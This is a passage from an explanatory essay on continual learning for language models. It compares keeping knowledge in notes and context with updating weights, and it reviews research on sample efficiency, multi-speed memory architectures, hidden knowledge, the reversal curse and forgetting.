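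The required increase in the window depends on how well the new version compresses its notes. If it can express everything in half the space, it starts with 250,000 tokens of notes. The old window then has room for only 25 more days, and lasting 50 days requires a window of 1.25 million tokens. If every later version also arrives on time and halves all the existing notes, the notes never exceed one million tokens in total, and a window of 1.5 million is always enough. That is a modest requirement, but the repeated halving is harder to achieve. After five releases, a memory that began at 1,000 tokens is down to about 31. By then it can be little more than a pointer to a document, and the model's recall depends on knowing when to open that document.

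A late release could also leave a firm without enough room for its notes. The essay elsewhere describes a new model every few months, and a 90-day wait would produce 900,000 tokens of notes, which would require a window of 1.4 million tokens from the start. A firm that ran out of room could have the current model condense the notes early, though presumably less skilfully than its successor would.

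### Notes in practice

Models already use memory and notes. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, ChatGPT and Claude write and store memories. Programmers who use Claude can keep a file called Claude.md, which the software passes to each new agent, and the essay's author uses a short one that points to much longer documentation. Leading laboratories also train their models to do something similar called compaction, in which a model that has nearly filled its context window writes a summary and continues from that. Lambert found in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory had become far better, and he noted that the main assistants were adding connections to the other software people use at work. These impressions from two heavy users show that memory features have improved, but they don't measure how much of a new job a model can learn through them.

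Because notes are text, the bookkeeper's firm can correct them when its financial year changes and delete what they hold about a client who asks to be forgotten. Both are much harder once a lesson is in the weights. However, the essay warns that the training scheme above might push models towards very dense notes that people struggle to read, which would make them hard to check. A penalty on length would push models further in that direction.

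Notes also carry over easily to a better model. A company whose model answers its phones can give the same notes to the next version on the day of release, and a more capable version will probably make better use of them. Learning in the weights doesn't transfer so easily. A LoRA adapter fits the layers it was trained with, so a company with its own adapter would normally have to train another for the new model. To do that, it would need to have kept the training examples, and it would have to test the result again. A company that expects a much better model in three months therefore has good reason to keep its knowledge in notes.

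### Crowded windows

A model may stop using its context window well long before the window is full. Epoch AI points to Vending Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes "derail", losing large sums with plenty of space left in the window. Users see something similar when a model keeps returning to earlier mistakes in a conversation, and many start a new chat to fix this. This undermines the arithmetic above, which treats the last token in the window as equal in usefulness to the first.

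Epoch AI says that frontier models are getting much better at using long contexts, and expects reinforcement learning on long tasks to help. Models can also work with material that is mostly kept outside the context window. A reader's reply to *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, in which the input is stored in a small programming environment. The model writes code to read the opening lines or search for a keyword, and it can call copies of itself to work on separate pieces. The reply reports large improvements on long-context tasks, including some that would have fitted in the window. With GPT-5, the typical cost was about the same with or without the method, but each run took several times as long with it.

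A separate objection is that long notes use a lot of memory and compute. By the fiftieth day of the worked example, the model carries 500,000 tokens of notes into every task to add another 1,000. The working memory that Engram's Dan Biderman compared with the weights grows in proportion to the length of the context, and *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) concludes that information has to move into the weights. O'Neill and Partridge work for Baseten, which sells model hosting, but the growth is a real property of the standard design. It is a strong reason to keep notes short and leave the detail on disk. Whether it is also a reason to train depends on how often the model needs the information, because a fact kept in a document uses memory and compute each time it is loaded, which adds up if every task needs it but amounts to very little if it comes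 up once a year.

### Skill and general ability

The more serious objection is that notes leave out the parts of a skill that can't be put into words. Epoch AI partly accepts this, but suggests several ways around it. A much larger context window could hold the original record of the work, so that the model learns from examples instead of a summary. The model could also use idle time to review its recent experience and draw connections within it. Or developers could store the experience as a learned version of the model's working memory, a dense block of numbers that holds more than a text summary.

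The last of these might well work, but it gives up most of the advantages of notes, because nobody can read such a block or correct one line of it, and a different model can't use it. The block is closer to the attached modules described earlier than to a note, even though the main weights stay fixed.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* deals with skill less directly. It separates having the right information, which notes can supply, from being more intelligent, which has to wait for the next version of the model. It argues that people are in much the same position. Adults keep gaining knowledge and skills, but their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems stops improving and later declines. People have to change their brains to store what they learn because their working memory holds only about ten things. If it could hold a lifetime of information, they might not need to.

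The comparison is useful for facts but fits skill less well. An accountant with ten years' experience is better than a new graduate at noticing that a set of figures looks wrong, and this ability is neither a fact she could write down nor a rise in her general intelligence. The essay counts such skill as part of the knowledge that notes are supposed to cover, but Patel denies that notes can cover it.

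Regular retraining is the obvious way to teach models skills that many customers need. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He takes this as a sign that a human-like learner is not close, since such a learner would make the effort pointless. He is probably right that the need for this training shows the limits of current in-context learning. It also shows that developers can teach a common skill once and give it to every customer, so each customer's notes only need to cover what is specific to them.

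Developers can also include records of real use in regular retraining. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a case in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from its coding tool and trains a new model on them every month. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but does not regard it as continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that the label may matter less than the time between releases. If that time shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the process would do the same thing as continual learning. But it would then also be changing the weights almost continuously, so the two positions would barely differ.

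Even with frequent releases, models don't learn what the developer never sees or has no reason to teach. In a reply to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the writer who runs Gwern.net recommends publishing notes and documentation where developers will collect them, so that each new model is trained on them. He expects this to add to the benefit of having notes in context. This suits a public website, but the bookkeeper's firm cannot publish its clients' accounts.

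The same problem affects other unusual work. A researcher interviewed by Snorkel AI, a company that prepares training data, links the recent interest in continual learning to the many uncommon uses of models, after years of teaching models a huge range of abilities instead of how to learn. A note is enough if the firm's way of spotting a suspicious invoice is easy to describe. But if the skill takes years of practice and only this firm needs it, the notes will miss part of it and the developer is unlikely to train for it.

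## The case that models need a different way of learning

On a third view, updating a model's weights after release would do little by itself to teach it any rare skill that a firm's notes can't convey and the developer has no reason to teach, because current training methods need far more examples than one workplace supplies. O'Neill and Partridge consider continual learning essentially solved for tasks like summarising documents, where a company has thousands of examples and can say what a good summary looks like, so it can fine-tune a model as often as it likes. They contrast this with the work of a human employee, who does many tasks that nobody could list in advance, and may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. The bookkeeper's correction is an instruction of this kind.

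### Learning for the future

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen says he thinks researchers concentrated on the wrong problems. They worked mainly on forgetting, and more recently on loss of plasticity, often in small networks that learned many tasks in turn. The early relearning experiments suggested that a forgotten task is often not fully erased. Lampinen cites newer studies in which researchers could still recover information about old tasks from a network's internal representations with a simple linear test. In other studies, the damage was greatest near the output, and retraining the last layers restored the old task fairly easily.

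Larger networks also forget less. In wide networks, the weight changes that different tasks require are sparser and overlap less. Pretraining reduces forgetting further, and this benefit increases with size. Lampinen also points out that developers take a single language model through pretraining, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, with very different data at each stage. This would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

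This is good evidence that a large model can go through big changes in its data without serious forgetting when a developer plans them. Developers choose the order of the stages, ease the transitions, and often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A model that learned from its users would get data in whatever order they supplied it, so forgetting could still be a serious problem after release.

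Lampinen thinks the larger remaining problem is that models don't build on what they know as well as people do. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand some of the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn a new field less efficiently and reliably than that background would suggest.

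"Learning for the future" means processing an experience so that it helps with tasks that have not come up yet. Ordinary training fits the model to the data it is given. A model that learned for the future might also infer the implications of that data and train on them, rehearse tasks it could meet later, or store the experience in a form it could reuse flexibly. After the bookkeeper's correction, for example, it could infer that her firm's second quarter ends in September, and that it should ask other firms when their year begins.

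Lampinen sees two ways forward. Notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough if developers combine them, in which case the main obstacle is cost, which is falling as smaller models match the performance of older, larger ones. Or developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights. Brains have several learning systems, but their timescales overlap, since connections between neurons can change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime. He doesn't choose between the two options, so his essay only partly supports the need for a new kind of learner.

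### The sample-efficiency gap

Patel goes further in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, arguing that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He sees little clear progress in sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but that applies to the upper end of his range, around 200 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion, the difference would be 100,000-fold.

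One objection is that evolution did our pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of trained weights. Evolution more probably found good settings and goals for learning. If so, the objection supports his case, because models would lack what evolution found. Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel answers that blind and deaf people receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

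Larger models do need less data, but the scaling law given earlier limits the saving. Suppose that α and β are equal. A developer who makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute then balances the size of the model against the data so that the two fractions, A/N^α and B/D^β, are the same. An infinitely large model would reduce the first fraction to zero. The second could double without raising the total error, so the amount of data could fall by a factor of

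2^(1/β)

which is about 10 when β is 0.3. Patel reaches a similar figure using the constants from the Chinchilla study, a well-known paper on scaling. A tenfold saving is tiny beside the gap he describes, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether. However, the formula only covers error in predicting text. Two models with the same error may differ in how quickly they learn a new skill, so the calculation doesn't rule out larger improvements there.

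In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c accepts the number but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining uses data very inefficiently, but the resulting model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its context window. Nobody designed a separate rule for this fast learning. If ordinary training produced it, more training of the right kind might improve it, for instance by rewarding models for writing notes that help later copies.

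Patel answers that each further skill still takes a lot of work to teach, even after pretraining. An educated person can learn another programming language without a large team of teachers, but developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample answers and marking schemes, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Training a skill into the weights takes this much effort, but learning in context can take much less. Both observations fit Lampinen's account that models often learn well in context, but that there is no general method for carrying what they learn beyond it.

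The gap may not matter for common work since, as Patel points out, a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions. Lampinen adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since language models seem to have produced new mathematical insights without learning as efficiently as a mathematician does. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger obstacle for a skill that only one firm needs.

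### Observation, action and a controller

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that learning is currently "outsourced" to engineers, who collect the data, choose the training method and decide when to change it. The paper proposes a three-part machine that would make these decisions itself.

System A learns by observation, and its closest equivalent in a language model is pretraining. For example, infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months but lose this ability by nine months, as they specialise in human faces. System A handles large amounts of data well, but it can't choose what to observe next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk, and corresponds to reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions but usually needs a great many attempts. System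 A could supply predictions that narrow down what System B has to try, and System B could seek out informative data for System A.

A controller, System M, would decide which of the two learning systems learns, from what, and when. It would monitor simple signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and open or close connections between the senses, the learning systems and a store of past experiences. The brain does something similar during sleep, when it shuts off most input and movement while it replays memories. System M could also consider how trustworthy a teacher is, which would matter a great deal for a model that learned from strangers.

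M's own rules would stay fixed during the machine's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would adjust those rules and the starting states of A and B according to how well each machine did over a whole simulated lifetime. This would take a huge amount of computation, because each lifetime provides only one data point and the process might need millions of them. O'Neill and Partridge would skip the outer process. They argue that evolution has already solved the problem of how to learn, so engineers can design a fixed strategy directly, much as aircraft designers did not have to evolve wings.

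Dupoux and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments, and they think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. Their diagnosis is useful before then, because a language model that updated on every conversation would still lack a way to decide which conversations to learn from.

### Updating at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) built and tested a more limited design in *Nested Learning*. They start from the transformer, the standard network behind language models. Its attention layers relate each new token to earlier ones in the context, so their working state changes constantly. Its feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, don't change after release. The researchers treat these as two extremes and add blocks that update at speeds in between.

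Their "continuum memory system" is a chain of feedforward blocks. Each block has its own interval, C, and changes its weights θ once every C tokens:

new θ = old θ − η × (sum of the error gradients over the last C tokens)

Here η sets the size of the step, and the gradients show how to change the weights to reduce the error. Over a text of 8,192 tokens, a block with C = 512 would update 16 times and one with C = 2,048 four times. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored. Slower blocks may still hold that information, and some of it can return to the faster blocks because training links the blocks' starting states.

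The full architecture, HOPE, puts a modified version of Titans, the memory network described earlier, in front of this chain. This version also generates its own learning targets and sets how strongly it updates. A variant called HOPE-Attention uses ordinary attention instead of the modified Titans.

For the continual-learning tests, the researchers adapted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They assigned different speeds to the existing feedforward blocks and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. They gave unmodified models the same extra training, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In one set of tests, the models sorted text into categories that arrived in stages, including 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The adapted models were more accurate than ordinary in-context learning and two specialised continual-learning methods.

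A more informative test had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in their context, either separately or one after the other. The ordinary model's performance fell dramatically when it learned the languages in sequence. A model adapted with three extra levels of memory did almost as well in sequence as the ordinary model had on each language separately. This also weakens the reply that models already learn quickly in context, since the ordinary model did much worse once it had to learn a second language. But these models are small by 2026 standards, and frontier models might do better.

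The researchers also trained two versions of HOPE from scratch, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger version averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. In a separate comparison, removing the multi-speed memory lowered the score by less than one percentage point, so most of that advantage apparently came from the rest of the design. HOPE was much worse than the transformer at exact recall. It scored 14.8% on a test of finding the right item among similar ones in a 16,000-token text, while the transformer scored 61.4%. HOPE-Attention scored 60.8%, which suggests that a practical system would still need ordinary attention.

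These results make it plausible that several update speeds help a model learn one thing after another, but they don't show that a model can keep learning through months of use, or that the benefit persists at the size of a commercial model. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, and regard it as a natural consequence of compressing information into a limited network. They did not compare their method with Cartridges, which trains a compact form of the model's working memory, because the two require such different amounts of computing resources. O'Neill and Partridge, who admit that they don't know the work well, object that Behrouz and colleagues' method needs too many arbitrary choices, such as how many speeds to use and how far apart to set them. A follow-up, *VisionHOPE* (2026), applies the self-modifying component to images and adds a limit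 on the size of its updates to keep them stable.

### When a memory outlives its code

Models with several learning parts face a further difficulty, according to an argument that O'Neill and Partridge attribute to the researcher Beren Millidge. In his account, a memory points to a pattern of activity spread across many neurons rather than containing the information itself, and continual learning changes those patterns. Suppose one part of a network sends signal X for "danger" and another part learns to respond to it. If the first part updates and starts sending Y instead, the second won't respond, even though neither has lost its own knowledge. A memory module trained on a model's internal representations could fail in the same way once the main weights change.

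The proposed remedy is to freeze the interface between the parts. Each part can keep learning internally, but it has to translate what it sends into a fixed code and decode what it receives. O'Neill and Partridge compare this to the critical periods of childhood, after which the sounds of a first language are largely fixed and new ones become harder to learn. HOPE might achieve something similar without a complete freeze, because its slowest blocks could serve as a fairly stable channel between the faster ones.

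The frozen part can never improve, yet everything learned later depends on it. If developers freeze it too early, the model keeps a poor encoding, but if they wait, some memories will already have broken. Notes in plain language avoid most of this problem, for the same reason they carry over easily to a new version of the model.

O'Neill and Partridge also claim that the cost of continual learning rises faster than a model's scope. They therefore predict a future of thousands of narrow models, which their company would be well placed to host. They offer no measurements of that cost, and Lampinen's evidence suggests the opposite, since large, broadly trained models forget less than small ones. But forgetting is a different problem from drift. A large model could keep answering old questions correctly while its internal representations changed enough to make a customer's stored memories useless.

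## How researchers measure what a model knows and what it could learn

The gap that Aubakirova and Bornstein describe between what models know and what they could know covers several failures. A model may have stored the fact that Volvo makes a bus called the B58, but answer "BMW" when someone asks who makes it. It may have been trained on text saying that Plato taught Aristotle, but be unable to say who taught Aristotle. It may draw the right conclusions from a news item in its prompt, but fail to do so after being trained on the same item. Or the information may not be in its training data, like the bookkeeper's April rule.

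These failures need different remedies, and only some of the failures call for learning after release. Researchers can measure the gap between what a model knows and what it could learn fairly well for facts they can look up or invent, but much less well for tacit skill and new discoveries. The case for changing the weights depends mostly on those two.

### Stored but not expressed

An ordinary test of factual knowledge gives the same zero to a model that never stored a fact and to one that stored it but failed to produce it. To tell the two apart, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model can rank correct answers above wrong ones. They collect correct and plausible wrong answers to a question, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

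K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

K depends on where the score comes from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple linear classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. If K is clearly higher with the probe than with the best external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

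They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. One question asked which company made the Volvo B58. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the true-or-false check in five, and the probe in all eight.

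Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

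The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not have learned the answers in training. But choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer, and these models are small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. They gave each model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model gave the answer in most attempts, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question about it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse.

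The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When they could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Size helped more with storage than with recall. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of missing facts from 85% to 23%, while recall failures grew as a share of the errors. Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

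Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four to count as knowing it, so even random errors would make storage look better than recall. However, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. That difference would be hard to explain if the storage test mostly measured noise. A more important limit is that developers very likely train on Wikipedia, so high scores there are little evidence of how much a model has stored from obscure sources.

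Reasoning helps on these questions even though they have no intermediate steps to work out. To investigate why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so some of the benefit must come from the extra computation alone. On the first set, however, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

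Real reasoning did better than filler because the model recalled related facts, which made the answer easier to find. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of these facts and gave it to the model with reasoning switched off, the model kept most of the gain. But the model can also produce false facts while it reasons, and these make a wrong final answer more likely.

Developers can also train models to recall facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning can teach models to use their stored knowledge better. This training changes the weights without adding new facts, and developers can do it before release.

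### Learned in only one form

A model can also fail because training stored a fact in a form that suits only some questions. The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts, they fine-tuned models on sentences that put the name first, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt gave the description and left the model to fill in the name, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

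The failure depends partly on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts appear only rarely even in trillions of tokens.

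For facts from ordinary pretraining, the reversal curse seems to be partly a problem of recall. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. Reverse multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had apparently stored the connection and could recognise the answer without being able to produce it. This is compatible with the experiment on invented celebrities, because those facts appeared in one direction only, while facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in other forms.

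Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one example of a wider weakness. They argue that learning in the weights usually fails to pick up information that is of no use at the time. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in the 1920s and later in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but when the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

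They claim that training a model on some material x and a task t generally doesn't enable it to use x for another task t′, even if it has learned t′ elsewhere. Suppose x is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", t is the question of whom Plato taught, and t′ is the question of who taught Aristotle. With x in the prompt, the model can answer both questions. After training on x and t, it can answer t without x in the prompt, but generally not t′. It has learned the fact and knows how to reverse a sentence, but nothing in training required it to combine them.

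One of their tests used codebooks that each matched 40 input symbols to output symbols. The researchers trained a small transformer on definitions of the codebooks and on messages encoded with them, but for some codebooks they left certain symbols out of the messages. Afterwards the model could reproduce the definitions, and could encode the missing symbols if a definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on those symbols was close to zero. In another test, an agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze. It had often passed the other five, but was much worse at finding them when they became the goal.

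The researchers then gave the models retrieval, placing the relevant earlier document in the context along with irrelevant ones. This solved the codebook and reversal tests. In the mazes it helped significantly, but performance stayed well below that for practised goals. Larger training batches did not produce the same improvement. But the retrieval was an "oracle" that always included a relevant document, which no real search can guarantee. Models also had to learn how to use the retrieved documents. When the researchers removed the training examples that showed how to use information within a single document, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks.

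These were small models on artificial tasks, so the near-zero scores may not apply to a frontier model. Still, the models in these tests that could look up an original record used their experience more flexibly than those that had only absorbed it into their weights, which is evidence against the image of the filing cabinet that has learned nothing. The bookkeeper's model might have the same problem if its developer trained it on her corrected reports. It could begin every quarterly report in April but still work out her tax deadlines from January.

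### Usable in the prompt but not after training

A direct way to measure what a model loses when a lesson moves into the weights is to give it the same material in two ways and compare the results:

gap = (accuracy with the material in the prompt) − (accuracy after training on it, with nothing in the prompt)

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. With all 3,600 training examples from the celebrity data in its context, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, the model's accuracy was near zero, and it consistently chose names it had seen as answers during training, whatever the question.

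The gap was smaller on a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers replaced the key words with nonsense so that pretraining could not help, and spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. In-context learning was still better overall, including on conclusions that followed from two separate facts. But fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, since related facts offered another way to reach the answer. Both methods struggled to draw conclusions about a category when the model had learned only which larger category it belonged to. The comparison may even have favoured fine-tuning, because in the largest sets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, to avoid interference between them.

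To close the gap, the researchers gave the model the documents in its context and had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions. They then fine-tuned it on these together with the originals. This closed the gap on the celebrity data and sometimes produced better results than in-context learning. In-context performance is therefore a useful standard of comparison, but not an upper limit on what training can achieve.

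Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested something closer to learning after deployment. They wrote 75 short news items about mathematics, programming, scientific discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The two smallest did poorly even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 billion weights or more did well with the news in the prompt, but poorly after simple fine-tuning on it.

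Park and colleagues also had the models prepare their own training material. Paraphrases of the news helped little. Having a model write questions about an item, and answer them with the item in view, worked much better. For the larger models, this brought accuracy in mathematics and programming close to that of in-context learning, though a gap remained in the other subjects. The researchers generated 1,024 practice conversations for each news item of one or two sentences, which fits the complaint that training uses examples inefficiently. Larger models reached similar accuracy from less training data, but the evidence for this trend is preliminary and comes from the mathematics questions.

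Another result suggests a problem with training on users' conversations. When each practice conversation began with the news item, the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. The researchers call this contextual shadowing. Training changes the weights less when the model predicts the next token well, and the news item made the answers easy to predict. The push towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If, for example, the news item raises p from 0.25 to 0.99, then 1 − p falls from 0.75 to 0.01.

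Real conversations often have this form. On Monday, for example, the bookkeeper's correction came before the correct reports. Ordinary training on the transcript would teach the model very little about April, because the model could predict the reports from the correction. Context distillation, described earlier, avoids this by hiding the correction from the student model.

Fine-tuning sometimes harmed in-context learning as well. In most runs, as models got better at answering without the news in the prompt, they got worse at answering with it, at least temporarily. The researchers don't know exactly what caused this decline, but longer training often reversed it.

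### Outside the data

Models lack some information because it is too recent or too private to be in the training data. Researchers can simulate this by inventing facts, as in the experiments above, and measuring how well a model uses them once it has them. It makes less sense to measure how much a model is missing beforehand, because it lacks the private rules of nearly every firm in the world, and there is no natural limit to how many such facts a test could include.

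Tacit skill is harder to measure. Researchers can score how well a model reads medical scans without putting the skill into words. But to measure how far the model falls short of what it could learn, they also need to know how good it would become with the right experience, and the performance of human experts is only a rough guide to that. Aubakirova and Bornstein contrast a model that looks up how a user answered an email before with one that understands the user well enough to anticipate the next reply. They don't measure the difference, but researchers could test it by comparing a model's predictions with replies the user wrote later.

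Of these experiments, a preliminary one by Lampinen and colleagues comes closest to testing a skill. Gemini learned an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, then had to combine the procedure's rules in new ways. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. But the procedure had written rules, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with a skill that is hard to write down, like playing the saxophone.

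Discoveries that nobody has made have no answer key at all, so researchers can judge them only after a system has produced something.

### How much the weights can hold

The size of a model limits how many facts it can store. From the experiments with random strings described earlier, Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had estimated about 2 bits in 2024. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights can hold 200 billion bits, or 25 gigabytes. The higher estimate gives 45 gigabytes, and the 0.785 bits from the work on grokking gives about 10. Morris and colleagues measured small models, so applying their estimate to one this large is an extrapolation.

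Lack of capacity is unlikely to be what prevents a large model from learning the bookkeeper's rule. If a firm's financial year is equally likely to begin in any of the 12 months, storing the month takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Storing it for a million firms would take 3.6 million bits, or 1.8 million weights at 2 bits each. The firms' names would take more space, but the total would still be a tiny part of the model's 25 gigabytes.

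Storage capacity doesn't limit skill in the same way, because one rule can answer far more questions than a model could store answers to. There are a trillion ways to pair two whole numbers below one million. Each sum takes up to 21 bits, so a table of all the answers would fill about 2.6 terabytes, roughly 100 times the capacity of the example model. The method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one fits into a few lines of code, and a network that has learned it can answer all trillion questions without storing each sum.

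Skills take up some space in a model, and many depend on stored facts. A doctor needs to know the names of diseases as well as a method of diagnosis. But researchers have no agreed way to count the bits in a skill, so they can't calculate how many skills a model has room for. Capacity may also affect learning indirectly. Lampinen suggests in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that larger models learn more partly because they can retain a rare pattern until it next appears in the data.

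### Which gaps learning after release could close

A model that fails to recall a fact already in its weights needs better elicitation, which may come from more reasoning, a better prompt or additional training before release. Updating the model on its users' conversations might also give it useful practice at recalling facts, but a developer can provide that practice once for everybody.

When a model has learned something in only one form, retrieval can help if the operator has kept the original text and the search finds it. Training on rephrasings of the text and conclusions drawn from it can also help, but a person or the model has to guess which uses will matter later. Updating the weights more often would not solve the problem, since the model could learn each new thing in only one form too. The gap between prompting and training is also more an obstacle to learning in the weights than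 a reason for it, because where the gap is large, information is more useful in the context.

A model needs to take in something new only when the knowledge is missing from its training data. Notes, search and regular retraining can supply missing facts, which leaves tacit skill and perhaps discovery as what a model might have to learn after release. Researchers measure these parts of the gap least well, so a large gap on a test of facts is weak evidence that models need to keep learning after release.

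No single number can describe the whole gap. The measures use different units, including bits, ranked pairs of answers, facts recalled and differences in accuracy. They also overlap, because a model may fail a reverse question through poor recall or because training never made the connection. Writing a missing fact into the weights may turn a storage gap into a recall gap, if the model can't produce the fact when needed. Even for the same models and the same Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues found shortfalls of 2–5% for storage, 11–12% for recall with reasoning, and 26–34% for recall without it.

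## Whether facts written into the weights one after another remain usable

Suppose a developer writes into a model's weights the rule that the bookkeeper's year begins in April, then adds nineteen facts about other firms over the following weeks. Capability can grow with use only if the model still applies the rule when she next asks for a quarterly report. People who favour notes see no need to take that risk, and those who want a different way of learning expect the model to lose the rule under current training methods. This is the first disagreement between the three views that experiments can at least partly settle.

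Most experiments described so far taught a model one body of material and tested it immediately. A model that learns after release also has to keep each lesson through all later updates.

### How far a model moves

Fine-tuning usually trains a model on text that somebody else wrote. On-policy training, such as ordinary reinforcement learning, uses the model's own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but the model lost much more of what it could do before, especially when the new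 task was mathematics.

The researchers traced the difference to how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

D = average over prompts x of Σ π₀(y|x) × log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

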